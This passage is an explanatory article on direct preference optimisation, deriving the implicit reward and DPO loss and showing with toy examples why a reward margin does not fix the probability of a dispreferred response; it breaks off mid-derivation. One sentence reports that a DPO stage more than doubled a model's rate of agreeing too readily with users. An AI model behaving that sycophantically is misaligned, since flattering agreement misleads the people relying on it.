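# The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation and the probability of dispreferred responses

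## Preference pairs, reference models and the question a margin is meant to answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. During training, the software logs a figure called the reward margin, and many people take its growth as a sign that the worse responses have become less probable.

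Suppose a training log shows an average reward margin of 5, and the colleague who must approve the model asks how likely it now is to give the bad answer. The margin alone isn't enough to tell. It is the difference between two responses' scores, each measured relative to an earlier version of the model and scaled by β, a multiplier chosen before training. The standard logistic formula converts a margin of 5 to 0.7%, but this is the estimated probability that the bad answer would be preferred to the good one, not the probability that the model will generate it.

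### The probability of a whole response

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the step probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give in this form:

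π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y the response and y₁, y₂, y₃ its tokens. The symbol π stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. A product of several hundred numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so software adds logarithms instead:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

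This sum is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A fall of one nat divides a probability by e, about 2.72, and a fall of three nats divides it by about 20. A token with probability 0.37 contributes about −1 nat. If the tokens in a 200-token response average −1 nat each, the response has a log probability of −200 and a probability of e^−200, or roughly 10^−87.

Nothing is wrong with such a response, which may be exactly the sort of thing the model usually produces. There are so many ways to word a 200-token response that each exact wording, good or bad, has a minute probability. So the literal answer to the colleague's question, for one particular bad text of ordinary length, is "practically never", as it was before training. The colleague presumably has in mind a kind of answer, in any wording, which has a much larger probability.

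### Change since the reference model

Since absolute probabilities are this small, DPO works with changes in them. The baseline is the reference model, π_ref, a frozen model that training leaves alone. In the widely used software that Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents, the reference defaults to the model as it stood before DPO began. For any response, the log-ratio is its change in log probability since then:

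log-ratio = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The subscript θ marks the policy under training. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every log-ratio starts at zero. A response's implicit reward is its log-ratio multiplied by β, and the reward margin, M, is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The word "reward" is justified by a result about optimal policies. The software logs the two rewards and the margin separately, all with β included.

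The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, a chat model trained with DPO in 2023, gives average implicit rewards for pairs outside the training data. At the end of training, these were −4.52 for preferred responses and −8.32 for dispreferred ones, a margin of 3.80. The logged values fit a β of 0.1, so a reward of −8.32 means that the average log probability of a dispreferred response fell by 83 nats, from about −257 to −340. For a response at that average, the probability dropped from around 10^−112 to around 10^−148. Calculating this fall requires the dispreferred response's own reward, because the margin gives only the difference between the two rewards.

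The preferred response had the higher implicit reward in 78% of those pairs. In the other 22%, the margin was zero or negative, even though the average margin was 5.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l. The subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser", terms some authors use for the two responses; others use "chosen" and "rejected". The label records just the order of the two responses, so y_w may be excellent or only less bad than y_l.

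To get from orders to numbers, most work on preference learning uses the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, so comparisons alone cannot show how good either response is in absolute terms.

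With a margin of 5, the formula gives the preferred response a 0.993 probability of winning and the dispreferred one 0.007, which is the source of the 0.7% figure. This is the predicted probability that a judge choosing between the two responses would pick the dispreferred one, assuming the judge's rewards match the implicit rewards. It is not the probability that the model will generate that response. Two responses that the model generates half the time can have a margin of 5, and so can two responses that it will never generate in practice.

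The origin of the pairs also matters. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, people label pairs of responses sampled from the reference model, so the dispreferred response is at least something that model was apt to write. Much current data has a different source. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a family of open models from Swiss universities, describes collecting responses from 24 models of very different sizes, scoring them with another model and, for one stage of training, pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family, describes deliberately choosing poor dispreferred responses, following the "delta learning" idea that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*,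 the preferred responses in those pairs came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Text from a model that small may have been improbable under the reference model from the outset, and training can lower its probability a long way without correcting the mistakes that the model being trained is prone to make.

### Reward maximisation with a penalty for drifting

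The multiplier β comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually start by fine-tuning a model on good example responses. They then fit a separate reward model to preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses that score highly.

Left to itself, the last step tends to go too far. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that chases its scores can wander off into text where the scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives for two general distributions and which here takes the form:

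KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) × [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The bracketed term is the same log-ratio, so KL divergence is the average log-ratio, in nats, over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. Because the average is weighted by the policy's probabilities, a response that the policy now almost never produces adds almost nothing to it, however far that response's log probability has fallen.

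The full objective, averaged over prompts, is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

so β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. It shares the name "temperature" with the setting that makes generated text more or less random, but it is a different quantity and acts only in training.

A toy prompt with just three possible responses shows the trade. The reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2, the dispreferred response 0.3, and a third response, which is in no training pair, 0.5. In nats these are −1.61, −1.20 and −0.69. Let the preferred response have a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0, and compare three policies:

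| Policy (preferred, dispreferred, third) | Expected reward | KL, nats | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (the reference itself) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.107 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.609 | −0.61 | 0.84 |

The rewards and the reference are the same in both columns. At β = 1, the moderate policy in the middle row does best of the three, and the policy that always gives the preferred response does worse than no training. At β = 0.1, the penalty for diverging from the reference is smaller, and the policy that always gives the preferred response does much better than the other two.

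In the middle row, the preferred response has doubled in probability (a log-ratio of 0.69) and the dispreferred one has lost a third of its probability (−0.41), so the gap between their log-ratios is 1.10 nats. The margin recorded in a training log is this gap multiplied by β, so the same policy would have a margin of 1.10 with β = 1 and 0.11 with β = 0.1.

The probability of the third response has also dropped, from 0.5 to 0.4, although that response was not in the labelled pair. With a real prompt, the third response stands for everything the model could say other than the two texts in the pair, which is nearly all of its behaviour. Training also changes these responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed too readily with users more than doubled after the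 DPO stage, and that the rise persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

### What DPO changed, and where it is in use

RLHF in this form needs a second trained model to supply rewards, and fresh samples from the policy throughout the reinforcement-learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can pursue the same penalised objective without either, by training on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method matched or beat the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

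Later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. Lambert rates it slightly below reinforcement learning when both use the same data, but says it is still widely used because it is simple and quick to iterate on. Recent model reports also show it in use, though at different stages of training. Olmo 3 uses it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, which prepare the policy for it with fewer resources. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes using DPO after reinforcement learning to refine conversation, in an online variant that samples new responses from the current policy during training.

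Apertus 1.5 also went through preference training after reinforcement learning. The smaller model was trained only online. The larger one was trained first on a fixed set of pairs and then online, because online training alone had led to short, brittle responses. Xu and colleagues report that preference training raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. They set β to 25 in the fixed-data stage, which used a length-normalised loss, and to 0.1 in the online stage. Because of these differences, the same margin in the two stages would correspond to quite different changes in the model's response probabilities.

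*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a narrower use of DPO, an experiment with preference pairs from 2,000 mathematics and science problems. After training, the model's rate of calling nonexistent tools fell from 1.25% to zero on one test. Microsoft (2026) has published a guide to DPO on its Foundry platform. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, according to its *Direct preference optimization* page, but eligible existing customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

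A DPO run can do well on its own training measures and still make the model worse. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first DPO run that converged but produced a model that scored below the one it started from. The model routes each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the developers got the gains they wanted only after switching off the mechanisms that balance load between them.

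People nonetheless use the margin for different purposes. *MINT* (2026), which trains a model for emotional-support conversations, treats a margin that rose steadily to about 1.8 as a sign of stable optimisation. This is a claim about the training process, and a falling loss on held-out pairs supports it. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) gives the margin a harder test by using it to predict which of 16 DPO configurations yields the best agent. The margin could be high even when correct responses had become less probable than under the reference model, and the sign of the preferred response's own reward was a better predictor.

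## Deriving the optimal policy, the implicit reward and the DPO loss

The implicit reward gets its name from an exact formula for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work, solved it for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The algebra uses only the rules of logarithms and one inequality, and Lambert works through it line by line in *Lecture 6*.

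### The policy that maximises the penalised objective

Fix a prompt x and a reward function r. Since the KL divergence is the policy's average log-ratio, the objective for a policy π is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Taking −β outside the sum and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) turns this into

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) × log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence. The denominator is the reference probability of each response times a factor that grows with its reward, but these products do not add up to one. Their sum is the partition function:

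Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on π. Changing the policy therefore changes only the KL term, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So π* is the only optimal policy. Its score is β log Z(x), and any other policy scores lower by β × KL(π ‖ π*).

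Here is the calculation for the toy prompt with three responses, with β = 0.5:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reward r | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| exp(r/β) | 7.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of probability and factor | 1.48 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Optimal probability (product ÷ Z) | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The products add up to Z ≈ 2.28, so the best possible score is 0.5 × log 2.28, or 0.41. At this β, the reference scores 0.20, the moderate policy (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.35, and always giving the preferred response scores 0.20.

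Nobody can compute the sum for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly, even for a developer who already has a reward model.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

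r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So anyone who knows the optimal policy and the reference model can recover the reward, except for β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. In the toy example, β times the log-ratio is 0.59 for the preferred response and −0.41 for each of the others. Adding β log Z(x), which is 0.41, gives the original rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

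In the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The sum over 10^1000 responses has gone, and what remains needs just four log probabilities, two from each model.

The optimal policy is still unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place, so that β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) becomes the implicit reward r̂(x, y) and the expression inside σ becomes the reward margin M. Training then looks for the θ that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising

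L(θ) = −E[log σ(M)]

where E is the average over the preference pairs. The loss on a pair is log 2, or 0.69, while the policy still equals the reference. It is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Developers use the same logistic loss to fit a separate reward model, and the only change here is where the rewards come from.

### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(M) with respect to M is −σ(−M). The reference model is frozen, so M depends on θ only through the policy's two log probabilities, and the gradient is

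∇L = −β E[σ(−M) × (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))]

A small enough descent step on a single pair widens the gap between the two log probabilities. Its effect on each one depends on how their gradients overlap.

The weight σ(−M) is the estimated probability that a judge would pick the dispreferred response. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, it starts at 0.5 for every pair because every margin starts at zero. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and rises to 0.73 at −1, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

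The main text of the DPO paper gives the correct gradient for anyone coding it by hand, but the last formula in the appendix derivation swaps the two responses inside σ. This error would give the largest weight to the pairs that are already best separated.

### Which reward the policy represents

Comparisons cannot determine the constant β log Z(x), because they depend only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. The constant doesn't affect the optimal policy either. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies both the numerator of the optimal policy and Z(x) by exp(10/β), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues place two reward functions in the same equivalence class if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

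Their Theorem 1 states that every class contains a function of the form β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. They also prove that each class contains only one such function. It is the member whose own partition function equals 1:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1

Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore rules out no pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences. It only settles the constant that the comparisons left open.

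Settling the constant can change a reward's sign. The dispreferred response in the toy example has a reward of 0 and an implicit reward of −0.41. At the optimum, every response with a reward below β log Z(x) has a negative implicit reward and so loses probability, and this threshold depends on all the other responses as well. The next table keeps the pair's rewards at 1 and 0 and varies the third response's reward, with β still 0.5:

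| Third response's reward | β log Z | Optimal probabilities (preferred, dispreferred, third) | Implicit rewards | Margin of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.65, 0.13, 0.22 | 0.59, −0.41, −0.41 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.47, 0.10, 0.43 | 0.43, −0.57, −0.07 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | −0.68, −1.68, 0.32 | 1 |

In the middle row, the third response's probability drops from 0.50 to 0.43 even though its reward of 0.5 is above the reference model's average of 0.45. In the bottom row, the preferred response's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05 because nearly all the probability goes to a much better response. Every row has a margin of 1 and is the exact optimum for its rewards, so these drops are not training failures.

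### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires the reference model to have full support, meaning that it gives every response a nonzero probability. If it gave a response zero probability, the response's log-ratio would be undefined, and no finite reward could make the optimal policy produce it. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every token some probability. In practice, a response with a reference probability of e^−300 would need a reward roughly 300β above β log Z(x) for the optimal policy to produce it regularly.

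**Bradley–Terry preferences, with labels in both orders.** Suppose that a fraction p of judges prefer y_w. The expected loss on the pair is then

−p log σ(M) − (1 − p) log σ(−M)

which is lowest where σ(M) = p. If the true rewards differ by 1, then p is 0.73 and the best margin is exactly 1. The minority labels are what stop the margin from growing further.

Many datasets have a single label for each pair, so p is 1 in the data and no finite margin minimises the loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, show that the minimisers then do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β, because driving the probability of y_l to zero is enough to minimise the loss. They add that trained models still resemble the reference because of early stopping, weight decay and similar constraints. But the derivation assumes optimisation without such constraints,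 so adding them makes the link to the RLHF objective less clear. Using a separate reward model does not solve the problem of single labels if developers fit it to the same labels with the same loss, because its reward differences also grow without limit.

The Bradley–Terry formula needs no assumption about judges if y_w always comes from one model, A, and y_l from another, B. The label then only records which model wrote which text. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular text in the pair is A's, and this has the Bradley–Terry form with log(A's probability / B's probability) as the reward. The Olmo 3 pairs, which use a larger and a smaller Qwen model, are roughly of this type. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where A is the reference model. It proves that β times the log-ratio, plus any constant, is then the only reward that leads to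 the target policy, as long as the change from B to the reference points in the same direction as the change from the reference to the target.

**Comparisons that link the responses.** The proof by Won and colleagues also assumes that the data cover every possible response, and DPO needs a similar assumption. With just one pair in the toy dataset, the loss fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, at 4.9 to 1. The policies (0.65, 0.13, 0.22) and (0.083, 0.017, 0.90) both have this ratio. To single out π*, the dataset needs a chain of comparisons linking each response to every other. No dataset of real text links all possible responses this way, so the probabilities of unlabelled responses depend on how the network generalises.

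The derivation assumes a policy class rich enough that π can be any distribution over responses. A network can't represent every such distribution, because even billions of parameters are far fewer than the number of possible responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO recovers the RLHF policy if the network can represent the true reward as a log-ratio. Otherwise DPO finds the closest available fit, and how often each pair appears in the data determines which fit is closest.

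Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^−θ : 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best one. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and the first usually wins, so DPO raises θ. If only those comparisons count and β is 5, the probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.27 and the average reward from 2.00 to 1.94. Maximising the penalised objective directly with the same policy would lower θ. The preference data in this example are unlimited and follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so more or better labels for the same mix of pairs would not help. How much this problem affects large networks is an empirical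 question, though Gopalan and colleagues report that a version of DPO with extra variables to loosen the fit agreed better with held-out human preferences.

Hu and colleagues also criticise the target policy itself. Suppose that the reference model already chooses among three responses in proportion to how strongly people favour them, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The matching Bradley–Terry rewards are the logarithms of these numbers. With β = 1, the optimal policy is proportional to the squares of the probabilities, or about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), so training makes the policy less varied even though it already matched people's preferences. In an experiment with the same three preference strengths and a β of 0.00001, DPO put all the probability on one response. Whether this is a fault depends on whether one wants varied answers or the best answer. The loss of variety comes from the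 KL-penalised objective, and DPO reproduces it.

### Does the optimum have to favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides a further condition. In their view, DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives y_w a higher probability than y_l, for every pair in the data. They start from an identity that follows directly from the definition of the margin:

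log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) + M/β

At the RLHF optimum, M equals the true reward difference. If the reference model favours y_l strongly enough, the right-hand side is still negative at this optimum, so the best policy under the penalised objective gives the worse response a higher probability. Yang and colleagues are correct about this. They also argue that in such a case RLHF stops at its optimum while DPO keeps raising the probability of y_w, so the two methods optimise for different things.

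A changed toy prompt puts this to the test. Let the reference probabilities be 0.01 for y_w, 0.49 for y_l and 0.50 for the third response, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and β = 0.5 as before. The RLHF optimum is about (0.07, 0.46, 0.47). The dispreferred response was 49 times as probable as the preferred one and is still 6.6 times as probable, so the proposed condition fails. The table gives the DPO loss on this pair at three margins:

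| Margin | Probability of y_l ÷ probability of y_w | Loss if every label favours y_w | Loss with Bradley–Terry labels (73% favour y_w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference) | 49 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 (the RLHF optimum) | 6.6 | 0.313 | 0.582 |
| 1.95 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.657 |

With Bradley–Terry labels, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which is the margin at the RLHF optimum. Moving the policy further, until the two responses were equally probable, would raise the loss. If the labels all go in one direction, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but it would fall in the same way if the reference model had favoured y_w. The loss depends only on the margin, so the reference model's ranking of the pair does not affect where the minimum lies.

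The proof that the condition is necessary goes wrong at this point. Yang and colleagues shift the RLHF optimum slightly towards y_w and show that the DPO loss drops, but they count only the labels on which y_w won. The drop they calculate depends on β, the reward difference and the size of the shift, but not on the reference model. The same argument would therefore "disprove" the equivalence in cases where their condition holds. Their proof of the opposite direction does use Bradley–Terry labels. They also concede in an appendix that substituting the policy for the reward is valid whichever response the optimum favours.

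With Bradley–Terry labels, full support, linked comparisons and a rich enough policy class, DPO and RLHF therefore share the optimum π*, whether or not π* ranks y_w first. Yang and colleagues' case against DPO is stronger when each pair has only one label, as is usual in practice, but the problem then comes from the labels and affects every pair.

What survives is a warning about reading margins. A positive margin means that the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's has risen since the reference model. For y_w to become the more probable of the two, the margin must pass a threshold:

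M > β log(π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x))

The threshold is 0.20 for the original toy prompt and 1.95 for the changed one, so a margin of 1 exceeds the first but not the second. If the reference model gives y_w the higher probability, the threshold is negative, and y_w can remain the more probable response even with a margin slightly below zero.

Thresholds can be large in practice. Yang and colleagues estimate that, with β = 0.1 and Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model, the RLHF optimum would rank y_l first in 45.5% of the preference pairs they studied. The difference between the reference model's log probabilities for the two responses had a standard deviation of 47 nats, while the rewards would shift the optimum by only 0.2 nats on average.

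That count is weaker evidence of a badly aligned model than it looks, because longer responses have lower probabilities. At an average of −1 nat per token, 47 extra tokens lower the log-probability by 47 nats. The reward figure is also odd, because a shift of 0.2 nats at β = 0.1 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, at which judges would prefer y_w only 50.5% of the time. Either judges have almost no preference between the paired responses, or the scores are not on the Bradley–Terry scale. The 45.5% mostly measures how often the reference model assigns y_l a higher probability as a complete text.

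Yang and colleagues' claim about the speed of training is better supported. If the reference model gives y_l a log-probability 47 nats higher than y_w's and β is 0.1, the two responses become equally likely under the trained model when the implicit reward margin reaches 4.7. By then the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. In their DPO runs from deliberately damaged reference models, many pairs stayed just short of equal probability.

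Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts an extra amount from the margin inside the loss, so that y_w has to get further ahead before the weight fades. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. With the damaged reference models, which they had first fine-tuned on dispreferred responses, CPO scored between 24% and 28% and DPO between 15% and 17%. The formula for the extra amount includes the reciprocal of each response's reference probability. For an ordinary 200-token response that is around 10^87, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version. The results suggest that pushing y_w past y_l can help when the reference model is poor. They don't show whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum, because CPO has a different optimum by design.

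## From a reward margin to the probability of the dispreferred response

A margin above the threshold β log(π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) makes the preferred response the more probable of the two, but it doesn't determine how probable the dispreferred response is. The usual argument is that a larger margin makes the dispreferred response less probable. In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) present Hard Preference Sampling, a method of training on one preferred response and many dispreferred ones. They add a condition to the usual argument, writing that "given a fixed reward for the preferred response", a larger margin means that the model is less able to generate the dispreferred responses. They offer this as an intuition and do not derive it.

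Zou and colleagues omit the condition elsewhere in the paper. They write in the introduction that "A high reward margin means less dispreferred or unethical generation", and in the abstract they treat less harmful content as a consequence of better margins.

The condition that the preferred response's reward stays fixed matters because the margin can grow when that reward rises or when the dispreferred response's reward falls. The condition also has two readings. If "reward" means the implicit reward, a fixed reward means that the preferred response keeps the same probability. "Reward" can also mean the reward r for which the policy is optimal, which equals the implicit reward plus β log Z(x). Zou and colleagues include β log Z(x) in their definition. Under this second reading, the preferred response's probability can change even though its reward does not, because Z(x) also depends on the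 dispreferred response's reward.

### The exact identity

Dividing the definition of the margin by β gives the log-ratio gap:

M/β = log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

Solving for the dispreferred response's log probability and taking exponentials gives

π_θ(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_l|x) × [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × exp(−M/β)

This holds for any two models that give both responses a nonzero probability, with no assumption about the labels, the training or whether the policy is optimal. The margin determines only the last factor. The factor in square brackets is the change in the preferred response's probability, which has to be obtained separately.

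The dispreferred response is less probable than it was under the reference model exactly when the last two factors multiply to less than one, which is when

r̂(x, y_w) < M

If the preferred response's probability has fallen or stayed the same, any positive margin means that the dispreferred response has become less probable. If the preferred response's probability has risen, the dispreferred response has become less probable only if the margin is larger than the preferred response's implicit reward.

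The condition can fail on the toy prompt, where the reference probabilities are 0.2 for the preferred response, 0.3 for the dispreferred one and 0.5 for the third. Suppose that training with β = 0.1 moves the policy to (0.6, 0.36, 0.04). The preferred response then has an implicit reward of 0.110, and the margin is 0.092. The margin is positive, yet the dispreferred response has become more probable, because both responses in the pair gained probability from the third.

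No probability can exceed one, so the preferred response can become at most five times as likely in this example. If the margin is above 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16, the dispreferred response must therefore have lost probability.

### Assumption: the preferred response keeps its probability

If the preferred response's log-ratio is zero, the factor in square brackets is one and the identity becomes

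π_θ(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_l|x) exp(−M/β)

This is the exact form of Zou and colleagues' argument, with "reward" read as implicit reward. If two trained models share a reference model and give the preferred response the same implicit reward, whether or not it is zero, the model with the larger margin gives the dispreferred response a lower probability. The two probabilities differ by a factor of exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between the margins.

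For the toy prompt, dividing the margin of 0.5 by β = 0.1 gives a log-ratio gap of 5 nats. Since e^−5 is 0.0067, the dispreferred response's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.0020. Because β is small, the fall is this large even though the same margin corresponds to a mild preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, with 62% of judges choosing the preferred response.

Nothing in the DPO loss keeps the preferred response where it was. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, driving the dispreferred response's probability to zero optimises the loss whatever happens to the preferred one. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* gives measurements that show the size of the resulting error. The experiments trained a 14-billion-parameter model with β = 0.1 and tracked 512 fixed pairs:

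| Source of the dispreferred responses | Change in preferred, nats | Change in dispreferred, nats | Log-ratio gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model itself | −6.8 | −16.3 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| A 3-billion-parameter model | −10.2 | −63.5 | 53.3 | 5.33 |

The log-probabilities of the dispreferred responses fell by more than the 9.6 and 53.3 nats estimated by assuming that the probabilities of the preferred responses had not changed. The falls were larger because the preferred responses had also become less probable. If the preferred responses had become more probable, the same assumption would have led to overestimates.

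The formula also applies to one pair at a time, so an average margin cannot simply replace M. Suppose half the pairs have a margin of 1 and half a margin of 0, for an average of 0.5. With β = 0.1 and the probabilities of the preferred responses unchanged, the dispreferred responses in the first half have lost almost all their probability, while those in the second half are exactly as probable as before. Putting the average into the formula would instead give 0.7% of the former probability for all of them.

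### No assumption beyond probabilities adding up to at most one

Someone who knows the margin and the reference probabilities, but not what happened to the preferred response, can still put a ceiling on the dispreferred one. Let

K = [π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × exp(−M/β)

The identity then reads π_θ(y_l|x) = K × π_θ(y_w|x), so K is the ratio of the two probabilities under the trained model. The two responses are different texts, so their probabilities add up to at most one, and π_θ(y_w|x) is at most 1 − π_θ(y_l|x). Substituting this gives π_θ(y_l|x) ≤ K × (1 − π_θ(y_l|x)), and therefore

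π_θ(y_l|x) ≤ K / (1 + K)

For the toy prompt at a margin of 0.5, K is 1.5 × 0.0067, or 0.0101, and the ceiling is 0.0100. A policy reaches the ceiling if it never gives the third response. No tighter bound is possible without information about responses outside the pair.

The ceiling is valid for any policy, but it can be too high to be useful. In the changed toy prompt, the reference model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the dispreferred one 0.49. The same margin of 0.5 then gives K = 0.33 and a ceiling of 0.25, so the dispreferred response might still account for a quarter of the model's answers. With long responses, the two reference probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, and the ceiling can be practically 1.

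The margin sets no matching lower bound on these probabilities. A policy can have a margin of 0.5 and give both responses probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, as long as their ratio is K.

### Assumption: an optimal policy, with only the dispreferred response's reward lowered

The other reading of a "fixed reward" concerns the reward function behind an optimal policy. Start from any reward function r and its optimal policy π*, lower the dispreferred response's reward by Δ, and leave every other reward alone. In the odds of the dispreferred response against everything else, Z(x) cancels:

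π*(y_l|x) / (1 − π*(y_l|x)) = π_ref(y_l|x) exp(r(x, y_l)/β) / Σ_{y ≠ y_l} π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sum on the right leaves out the dispreferred response, so it doesn't change when that response's reward falls by Δ. The dispreferred response's odds are therefore multiplied by exp(−Δ/β), which lowers its log-odds by Δ/β. The preferred response's reward margin over it grows by Δ.

If all three rewards in the toy example start out equal, the optimal policy is the reference model. Lowering the dispreferred response's reward by 0.5 at β = 0.1 reduces its odds from 0.43 to 0.0029, which is also its new probability to two significant figures. The probability it loses is divided between the other two responses in proportion to their original probabilities. The preferred response's probability therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.28, although its reward r has not changed.

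A common shortcut is to treat Z(x) as a constant and multiply the old probability by exp(−Δ/β). This gives 0.0020, the same answer as assuming that the preferred response kept its probability, and it is too low. If p is the dispreferred response's original probability, the correct value is larger than the shortcut by a factor of

1 / (1 − p × (1 − exp(−Δ/β)))

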